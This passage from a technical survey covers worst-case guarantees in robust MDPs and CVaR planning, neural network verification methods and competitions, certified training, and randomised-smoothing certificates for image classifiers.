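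The shape of the set still affects how hard the guarantee is to calculate exactly. Asadi and colleagues show that if the set limits the Euclidean distance from the nominal probabilities, exact calculation is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. Researchers posed that problem in 1976, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. This is mainly a theoretical obstacle, because value iteration can approximate the guarantee closely.

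### Learning the probabilities

Reinforcement learning finds a policy from experience, without a known model. Robust reinforcement learning looks for a policy that does well in the worst case over a set of models. Zhong and Ye cite work with three sources of data: a simulator that the learner can query in any state, a fixed record of past behaviour, and the learner's own interaction with the world.

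Narrower intervals require more data. Suppose fast flights have damaged 10% of parcels, and the designer wants an interval of 5 percentage points either side with 95% confidence. The designer needs 738 flights according to Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any true probability if the flights are independent and equally risky. An interval of 1 point either side, like the one for slow flights, requires about 18,400.

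A guarantee for the whole policy requires every interval to be correct. With 1,000 combinations of state and action, 95% confidence in each interval could leave 50 wrong on average. Achieving 95% confidence that all of them are correct, to within 5 percentage points either side, takes about 2,120 observations of each combination. That is less than three times the number needed for a single interval, but some states may be too rare or dangerous to observe that often.

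A robust learner may also fail to collect the data that would show its caution is unnecessary. The drone would switch to fast flights if it learned that their probability of damage was below 13%, but it cannot learn this while it flies slowly. To explore, reinforcement learning often assumes the best case within the same intervals instead. Flying fast then looks better, with a value of 1.5 against 0.9, and each fast flight supplies data that narrow the interval. This approach is sensible in a simulator, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee during learning.

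Problems with too many states to list in a table need further approximations. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that algorithms that improve a policy by gradient descent have to calculate its worst case repeatedly. If the search for the worst case stops early, it finds transition probabilities that are bad but not the worst, so the calculated reward is higher than the true worst-case reward. Training a controller against these probabilities may make it more robust, but its reward in training is not a proven lower bound.

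### Caution as robustness

Dietterich asked whether a planner who is cautious but has no uncertainty set also gains protection against errors in the model. He measured caution using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In his example, choosing a policy for its CVaR at the 10% level raised the CVaR from 3.06 to 3.94 but made very high rewards much less likely.

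Dietterich concluded that "acting conservatively confers robustness", citing the 2015 paper *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* by Chow and colleagues. In the result he describes, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors it chooses. The new probabilities must still sum to one, and the product of the factors along any possible sequence of states must not exceed a budget η. The lowest expected total reward the adversary can cause then equals the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α = 1/η.

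Suppose the drone makes two fast flights, each with a 10% probability of damage. There is a 1% probability that both parcels are damaged, giving a total reward of −16, and an 18% probability that exactly one is, giving −6. The worst 10% of cases are therefore the 1% at −16 and half of the 18% at −6, and their average reward is −7.

An adversary with a budget of 10 can achieve the same result by making damage certain on the first flight. This multiplies the probability of damage on that flight by 10 and uses up the budget, so the second flight keeps its 10% risk. The expected reward is 4 − 10 × 1.1 = −7. A rectangular adversary that could multiply probabilities by 10 on every flight would make damage to both parcels certain, giving a reward of −16.

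The single budget makes CVaR less pessimistic but also limits its guarantee. Suppose the true probability of damage is 15% on every flight instead of 10%. A run of six damaged parcels is then 1.5⁶, or 11.4, times as likely as the model predicts, which exceeds the budget. Such a run is very rare, so the CVaR might still be a good guide, but the proof no longer applies. CVaR therefore protects better against one large error in the model than against a small error repeated on every flight. The robust MDP with an interval of 5% to 15% covers the repeated error for any number of flights.

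### The failed decomposition

For each fixed policy, CVaR equals the worst expected reward. The policy with the highest CVaR is therefore also the most robust against this adversary, as Dietterich said, but the algorithm that Chow and colleagues proposed for finding that policy does not always succeed.

The algorithm relies on decomposing the CVaR of a fixed policy into a weighted average of its CVaRs from each possible next state, at new risk levels, with the weights chosen by the adversary. Chow and colleagues added the current risk level to the state and chose the best action for each pair of state and risk level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted the claim that this finds the best policy.

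Their counterexample has a single decision and a risk level of 50%. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In B it receives a reward of 10. In A it can choose a safe action that yields 0, or a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

With the safe action, the worst half of all cases are those that start in A, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the overall outcomes are −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst half consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

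The decomposition gives 4 instead. The adversary chooses how much weight to put on A, with the rest on B, and the expected rewards are as follows:

| Weight on A | Gamble | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

An agent must commit to one action before the adversary picks the worst weight for it. This gives −14 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action, the two CVaRs calculated above. The algorithm instead picks the better action for each weight, as if the agent could see the adversary's choice before acting. The adversary then avoids a weight of 1, because the agent would switch to the gamble, and the lowest value the adversary can reach is 4.

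The algorithm swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which can change the answer. The swap is valid for rectangular robust MDPs but not for the CVaR problem, and making the grid of risk levels finer does not fix this.

By the time Hau and colleagues found the error, several papers they list had used the decomposition, including *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* and one on motion planning for automated vehicles. Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the decomposition never assigns a policy a value below its true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

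### Which methods survive

Godbout and Durand traced the failure to inconsistent risk levels. In a version of the counterexample with a third action, the algorithm's policy takes the safe action in A if the risk level there is at most 0.5. The policy's true worst case requires a risk level of 1 in A, but at that level the policy would gamble, so no assignment of risk levels is consistent with both the safe action and the true worst case.

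They also showed that no improved algorithm could produce a single policy that is optimal for every initial risk level, which was one of the method's main attractions. In the same example, the best action in A is the safe one for an initial level of 0.25, the third action for 0.5 and the gamble for 0.75. The risk level on reaching A is 0.5 in all three cases, so a policy that depends only on the state and the risk level cannot take the best action in each. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

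The decomposition still correctly calculates the CVaR of a policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level. For value at risk, a quantile of the total reward, a similar decomposition does find the best policy. Hau and colleagues explain that the quantile involves a maximum over risk levels instead of a minimum, and this maximum can be swapped with the maximum over policies. For entropic value at risk, which limits the adversary by Kullback–Leibler divergence, they found that a published decomposition was wrong even for a fixed policy. They derived one that is correct for a fixed policy, but like the CVaR decomposition, it fails to find the best policy.

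An older method for CVaR avoids the problem by keeping track of the total reward so far. It uses the formula

CVaR = max over z of [z − E(shortfall below z)/α]

where the shortfall is z minus the total reward, or zero if the reward is higher. For any fixed z, minimising the expected shortfall is an ordinary MDP in which the state includes the running total. The planner solves this problem for many values of z and keeps the best result.

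In the drone example, two slow flights, each with a 2% probability of damage, have a CVaR of −2.00 at the 10% level. A slightly better policy flies the first parcel slowly and the second fast only if the first is damaged. With z = 2, its expected shortfall is 0.396, so its CVaR is at least 2 − 3.96 = −1.96. It does better because damage to the first parcel already puts the outcome among the worst 10%. Within that group CVaR is a plain average, so flying fast helps because it has the higher expected reward.

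The policy therefore has to depend on what has already happened, which makes the method computationally demanding. Godbout and Durand note that many researchers considered the method impractical because the running total can take a continuous range of values, so they turned to risk levels, which always lie between 0 and 1.

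## Proving that a neural network withstands bounded input changes

The planners in the previous section could list their states in a table. A drone that steers by camera faces far too many possible images for that, so it usually relies on a neural network to turn each image into a label or a command. A change too small for a person to notice can make such a network give a wrong answer, and an input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Programs called verifiers try to prove that no change within a stated limit will cause a wrong answer.

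### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of x. These inputs form a norm ball, whose shape depends on how distance is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so its ball is a box, like the uncertainty set in Soyster's method. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, so its ball is round. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and an L∞ radius of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two steps.

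Proving robustness means showing that the correct label's score stays above every other score throughout the ball. This is a worst-case problem over an uncertainty set, but the duality argument that simplified the budgeted constraints does not apply because the scores are not linear in the input.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and as complete if it declares every true property true. Either quality is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A program that searched for adversarial examples and declared the network robust whenever it found none would be complete but not sound, because failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists.

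Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. Attacks give an upper bound on the share that is both correctly labelled and robust, because a successful attack proves that an input is not robust. The true share lies between certified accuracy and this upper bound.

### Interval propagation

In a simple example, a network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and each may change by up to 0.1. Its two hidden neurons compute relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₁ + x₂), where relu(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is the second neuron minus the first. The designer wants to prove that the output stays above 0.7.

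Interval propagation computes lower and upper limits for each layer of the network in turn. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and their sum between 1.3 and 1.7. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The lower limit on the output is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the upper limit is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Since 0.6 is below 0.7, the method cannot prove that the network is robust to these input changes.

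The claim is still true. With both neurons positive, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The calculated range is too wide because interval propagation allows x₁ to be low in one neuron and high in the other at the same time. The rectangular model of the drone had the same flaw, since it allowed a headwind in both directions. The true range always lies inside the calculated one, so interval propagation is sound, but it is not complete because it can fail to prove claims that are true.

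### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

A better method represents each neuron by a linear formula in the inputs instead of two numbers. In the example, x₁ then cancels, so the formula for the output is 2x₂. Its lower bound is 0.8, which proves the claim.

The formulas are exact here only because neither neuron switches between its two modes, passing its input on and returning zero. Suppose each input may change by up to 0.4. The difference x₁ − x₂ now lies between −0.3 and 1.3, so the first neuron can be in either mode. Over that range, relu(t) never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, 0.8125(t + 0.3). Replacing the first neuron by this line gives

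output ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3)

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.05, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1. The output's true minimum is 0.2, so a claim such as "the output stays above 0.1" is again true but unproved.

Branch-and-bound closes this gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first neuron passes its input on and the output is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is below x₂, the first neuron returns zero and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7. The claim holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

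| Method | Lower bound, changes up to 0.1 | Lower bound, changes up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Linear bounds | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Linear bounds with one split | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True minimum | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A verifier can also split the range of an input. With changes of up to 0.1, splitting the range of x₁ into four equal pieces raises the interval bound to 0.75 in the worst piece, which is enough to prove that the output stays above 0.7. Splitting the range of x₂ instead leaves the worst bound at 0.6, no matter how small the pieces are. The choice of what to split therefore greatly affects the running time.

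The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. It also tightens the bounds by gradient ascent and uses the conditions from each split when calculating later bounds, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

### Why exact verification is hard

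Every neuron that could be in either mode may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce over a billion. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance quickly unless many other problems thought to be intractable can be solved quickly too.

Encoding the 3-SAT problem as a network shows why. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or not q or r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron relu(q − p − r) equals 1 when this clause is false and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so it equals 1 only if every clause holds.

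The inputs could also be fractions, which the puzzle does not allow. The second output rules them out by summing p − relu(2p − 1) over all the variables. This expression is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input between 0 and 1 makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that could always settle this question quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly. Verification is also no harder than NP, because linear programming can find a counterexample once we know which neurons are active at one.

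Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that encodes 100 such puzzles, half of them solvable, to test whether verifiers give correct answers. Verification is hard in the worst case, but not for every network, and the difficulty depends heavily on how the network was trained.

### Training for proofs

Adversarial training attacks a network's training images and teaches the network to label the altered images correctly. The resulting networks resist attacks well but are nearly impossible to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 2/255, a strong suite of attacks called AutoAttack failed on 73% of the test images. A verifier given up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried, though many of the others may also be robust.

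Certified training calculates bounds on the scores at every training step and penalises the network for its worst case under those bounds. In the small example, the designer could replace both hidden neurons with a single neuron, relu(x₂), whose output weight is 2. Over the original box, this network gives the same outputs, and interval propagation finds their exact range, 0.8 to 1.2. Certified training steers the weights towards networks like this one. It also rules out many accurate networks whose bounds are loose, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

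Training works best with plain interval bounds, even though these are the loosest. According to De Palma, tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and therefore harder to optimise. The best recent methods combine the loss on attacked images with the loss from interval bounds. The combined loss is not a valid upper limit on the worst-case loss, but the guarantee is unaffected because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

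Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, add a teacher to this recipe. Their network learns to reproduce, on attacked images, the probabilities that an adversarially trained network assigns to the clean ones. They compare the method, AD-CERT, with earlier ones on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | 2/255: standard accuracy | 2/255: certified accuracy | 8/255: standard accuracy | 8/255: certified accuracy |
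|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| Attacks and intervals mixed (MTL-IBP) | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| De Palma's teacher method (CC-DIST) | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Even the best of these networks loses a lot of accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 8/255, the AD-CERT network labels 53.7% of them correctly, compared with 73.6% for its teacher. A better verifier would hardly raise the certified figure, because the network labels only 36.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point above the share already certified. Progress at this radius has to come from different networks. SortNet, which does best at this radius, belongs to a family designed to limit how fast the output can change.

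### Lipschitz-bounded networks

The Lipschitz constant, which earlier limited how much a loss could rise, also limits how much a network's scores can change. If a two-class network outputs a score s whose sign decides the label, and its Lipschitz constant is at most K, then no input change smaller than |s|/K can alter the label. Given K, computing this certificate takes one run of the network and one division.

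Multiplying the limits for the layers gives a limit for the whole network. In the small example, the first layer stretches every L2 distance by exactly √2, the relu never increases a distance, and the output layer stretches distances by at most √2, so the whole network stretches them by at most 2. The output at the original input is 1. When each input changes by at most 0.1, the farthest points are the corners of the box, at a distance of 0.1√2, so the output is at least 1 − 2 × 0.1√2 ≈ 0.717. This also proves the claim that interval propagation could not prove.

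The product works so well here because the first layer's weights form an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so multiplying the limits adds no overestimate. In ordinary networks, the layers' overestimates multiply. If the limit for each of ten layers is twice as large as necessary, the product is 1,024 times as large as necessary, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

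Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build their network, LipNeXt, from orthogonal matrices throughout. Earlier designs needed heavy computation at every training step to keep the matrices orthogonal or nearly so. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by a small rotation, which takes only a few extra multiplications, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. It also replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts of some features by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, shifts with or without a change of sign are the only convolutions that preserve length.

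These changes let Hu and colleagues train networks with one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the larger network certified 41.2% of images at an L2 radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1, where an earlier Lipschitz network certified 14.2%. On CIFAR-10, however, going from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius from 45.9% to 43.3%, which they attributed to overfitting on a small dataset. With extra synthetic images, a network of 512 million parameters certified 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

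The 81.7% is not directly comparable with AD-CERT's 65.1% because the two figures concern different norms. An L2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about two-thirds of one brightness step. An L2 ball would need a radius of about 111/255 to contain the whole L∞ box of 2/255, but the 36/255 ball lets a single value move by 36 steps, while the box allows at most 2. Certificates obtained by adding random noise also do best in the L2 norm, but they hold only with a stated probability.

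### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design, data and accuracy can differ greatly in how much a verifier can prove about them. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of 100 inputs per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

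Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements in certified accuracy are unconvincing, since they found none above 9.85 points in 11 papers and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. Their experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. They used ordinary training, with no attacks or bounds, and chose radii at which some proofs were starting to fail. At those radii, a slight difference in robustness between networks changes whether many inputs can be certified. Networks trained for certification withstand far larger changes on the same digits. AD-CERT, for example, reaches 98.5% at a radius of 0.1.

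De Palma repeated certified training six times on CIFAR-10 and found much less variation. The 95% confidence interval for the mean certified accuracy was ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 points at 8/255. If LipNeXt's training is anywhere near as stable, its eight-point gain is unlikely to be luck. But the order of the last few entries in the CIFAR-10 table may well be chance, because all the methods except SortNet lie within 0.6 points of each other at 8/255.

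Each proof remains valid despite this variation, so a designer might train many networks and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao tested this by splitting their 100 inputs into halves. For the digits, networks that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation between halves fell as low as 31%, though chance could explain much of that because each half had only 50 inputs.

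### The verification competition

Kaulen and colleagues report on an annual competition in which developers have compared their verifiers since 2020. In 2025, the competition had 16 benchmarks in its main track and nine in an extended track. They included image classifiers, aircraft controllers, malware detectors and database indexes. Most of the networks were small by current standards, although one image classifier had 138 million parameters.

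A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer cost 150, so guessing paid off only if fewer than one guess in 16 was wrong. The organisers scaled the results so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points. Seven tools finished:

| Tool | Score in the main track (maximum 1,600) | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples, exact rule | The same, with a small tolerance |
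|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox samples inputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation, which its developer calls unsound. The other tools' errors are more troubling, since a single false proof defeats the purpose of verification. The counts of false proofs may also be too low, because nobody knows the right answer to most problems and a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark addresses this by using only problems with hidden counterexamples, so every claimed proof is an error. A longer-term aim is for each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

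The last two columns differ because some counterexamples worked on one computer and failed on another. The organisers first accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on their own machines. They then recalculated the results with a tolerance of one part in a million, which admitted more counterexamples, so more of the claimed proofs counted as errors. They had not met this problem in earlier years. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced that the seventh competition would take place in Lisbon in July 2026.

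### The network that runs

Nearly every proof described so far concerns a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The network in a car or an aircraft uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. This rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits gives 100 + 0.4 − 100 = 0, but 100 − 100 + 0.4 = 0.4. A graphics processor divides long sums among many parallel units, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes together. The same network may give slightly different answers on two runs with the same input.

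Many verifiers account for rounding only in their own calculations, so their bounds contain the answer exact arithmetic would give. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds need not contain the answer the deployed network produces. They call this missing property practical soundness. To test for it, they modified a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its arithmetic, and ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on it. Every configuration certified behaviour that the deployed network could violate.

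Failures on this scale required someone to tamper with the network. Without tampering, rounding usually shifts the scores by tiny amounts, which matter only when the proved margin is close to zero. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) found such cases, in which an unmodified network violated a verifier's guarantee. The danger is greatest when a company accepts an outside supplier's network because the network has passed verification.

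Szász and colleagues suggest verifying the calculation that will actually run. If the deployed system always performs its operations in the same order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules, interval propagation is sound for the deployed network too. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for the orders that give the highest and lowest results, which Szász and colleagues suspect are NP-hard to find. They do not supply a practically sound verifier. Jia and Rinard mention the alternative of using quantised networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic.

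Either remedy makes an unstated assumption part of the threat model. A guarantee that covers one exact order of operations may no longer hold after an engineer updates a library or changes the processor, so someone has to repeat the proof.

### When a norm ball is the wrong threat

A proof for a norm ball covers small, independent changes to an image's pixel values. Sensor noise can take this form, but fog, a turned camera or a sticker on a road sign usually changes many pixels by far more than two brightness steps. The proof also covers only one image at a time and shows only that the label stays the same, so a verifier may well prove robustness for an image of a lorry that the network has mistaken for open sky.

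Some benchmarks in the 2025 competition use more realistic threats. One places a generative network in front of a digit classifier, and the task is to verify that the classifier is right for every slanted version of a digit that the generator can produce within set limits. The guarantee is only as realistic as the generator. Another covers movements of a robot's camera, but the example limits are only 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. A third involves verifying sentence classifiers over boxes that contain the numerical representations of a sentence and several paraphrases.

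The best-studied example outside image recognition is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It began as a probability model of the kind described in the previous section. Its designers treated an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process with random aircraft motion, a large penalty for collisions and a small one for unnecessary alerts. They then used dynamic programming to compute a table of the best advice for each situation. In ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, the advice is to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or to carry on.

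The table for ACAS Xu took up more than two gigabytes, too much for typical aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it, which together took up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. The networks only approximate the table, so researchers needed new evidence that properties of the table's advice also held for the networks.

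Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. One states that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise carrying on. Each property covers whole ranges of distance, angle and speed, so proving one reveals much more about the network's behaviour in flight than checking a small norm ball around one input. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The networks became a standard benchmark with 186 combinations of network and property. The 2025 competition allowed just under two minutes for each combination.

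Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. Each turn changes the positions of the aircraft, which changes the next input. A system could satisfy the property about approaching intruders and still alternate between advising left and right turns until the aircraft collided.

In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the complete loop for an early prototype of the compressed system. They started from collisions and worked backwards to find which earlier situations could lead to them. To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. Whenever this failed to prove safety, they made the grid finer, until they found situations that led to a collision even without rounding. They assumed perfect sensors, instant responses to advice, ideal turns and an intruder that flew in a straight line.

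Researchers now also hold a competition for this kind of analysis. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe it as complementary to the competition for single networks, because it tests how whole systems containing networks behave over time. These proofs need a threat model for everything in the loop, including the sensors, the aircraft's response and the other pilot. Bak and Tran found collisions even under generous assumptions, which made their finding stronger. If they had proved the system safe, the same assumptions would have limited the proof to intruders that never turn.

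## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

A verifier has to analyse the inside of a network, which becomes harder as the network grows. Randomised smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. If enough of the copies agree, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the input can alter that label.

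In smoothing, the designer generates the noise, so the noise model is correct. The designer of the stopping car, by contrast, had to assume that sensor errors were Gaussian, and rain could make that assumption false. Although the noise in smoothing is random, the guarantee covers every change to the input within a stated distance, even one chosen by an attacker who knows the whole network, provided the attacker cannot predict the random draws.

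Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved an early guarantee of this kind using tools from differential privacy, a theory of protecting personal data. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then found the largest radius that Gaussian noise can certify without further knowledge of the network.

### From noisy copies to a radius

For one image, the procedure has four steps:

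1. Make about 100 copies, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), and note the network's most common label.
2. Make a fresh and much larger batch of noisy copies, and count how often the same label appears.
3. Use the count to calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the probability of that label under noise.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

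Here Φ⁻¹(p) is defined so that a Gaussian variable has probability p of falling below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. The second batch has to be fresh because chance may have inflated the winning label's count in the first.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network answers "lorry" for 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.99, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. A change with that L2 norm could move one pixel value by 148 brightness steps, or a hundred values by about 15 each.

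The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, p could be as low as 0.9993, because a label with that probability would still come up on all 10,000 in one trial out of a thousand. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 0.80. With 100,000 copies the limit is 0.95. A radius of 1.0 takes about 220,000 copies, and 1.25 takes 24 million.

### Why the formula holds

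Suppose there are only two labels, "lorry" and "open sky", and the network classifies a share p of the noisy copies as "lorry". An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves all its noisy copies with it. How far can this reduce the share classified as "lorry"?

The proof has to allow for the worst network that fits the observed share. Moving the cloud makes the noisy images ahead of it more likely and those behind it less likely. The worst network therefore answers "lorry" behind some flat boundary and "open sky" beyond it, a step that the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics makes precise. To match the share p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original image. After the attack it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead, so the share of "lorry" answers is

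Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is less than the certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of 0.5 could lower the share from 99% to 63%, and one of 0.58 could lower it to 50%. No proof based on p alone can give a larger radius, because a network with this flat boundary would change its answer just beyond R.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote, not to the original network. A car whose engineers certified the vote but ran the network only once per image would have no guarantee. Classifying an image takes fewer noisy copies than certifying the result, but the smoothed classifier sometimes abstains. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of images, while a vote of 10,000 abstained on 1%. They also note that an attacker can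 stay inside the certified radius and still make the vote so close that the system abstains. This matters for a car because it has to act even when its classifier abstains.

Each certificate also has a chance of being false, usually at most one in a thousand. Hu and colleagues, who built the deterministic LipNeXt networks, consider even this too high for security-critical uses and argue that lowering it takes many more copies, but the increase seems moderate. Reducing the maximum chance to one in a million lowers the limit for 10,000 copies from 0.80 to 0.75, and doubling the number of copies restores it to 0.80.

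### Noise and accuracy

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also obscures the image, which lowers p. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, have since raised these figures by removing most of the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The theorem still applies because it doesn't depend on how a classifier works inside, so the diffusion model and the ordinary classifier can be treated as a single classifier.

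Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give these certified accuracies for the method, with 10,000 copies per image:

| Dataset and noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
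| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

Certified accuracy is higher on ImageNet, even though it has 1,000 classes instead of ten, partly because its images are larger. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so a large image stays recognisable under noise that would obscure a small one. On ImageNet, smoothing also certifies a far larger share of images than the deterministic LipNeXt, which certified 22.4% at a radius of 1.0.

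The low figures for CIFAR-10 at large radii are worth very little. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust at every radius, and recommends reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy. A classifier that labelled every CIFAR-10 image a cat would have a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius, about twice the table's figure at radius 2.0.

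No single noise level is best at every radius, so Sun and colleagues choose one for each image. Because an attacker's change to the image might also change the chosen level, they smooth the program that makes the choice, certify a radius within which the choice stays the same, and take the smaller of that radius and the classifier's. Their system beat an earlier per-image method on ImageNet at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, with 60.6% against 55.8% at 0.5. But a fixed noise level of σ = 0.5 did better than both at those radii. The new method is mainly useful to a designer who doesn't know in advance which radius will matter.

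*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracy of 36.8% on CIFAR-10 and 41.1% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0. Its method adds randomness inside a network whose blocks can each at most double the distance between two inputs. The paper applies the same limit to any stack of blocks, but these limits multiply, so two blocks could quadruple the distance. The argument as stated therefore does not support the reported radii. The paper's table also lists certificates at a radius of 1.5 for an earlier smoothing method with σ = 0.25. Under the standard formula, certifying that radius would take about seven billion noisy copies of the input, all given the same label.

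### Changes measured by the largest pixel

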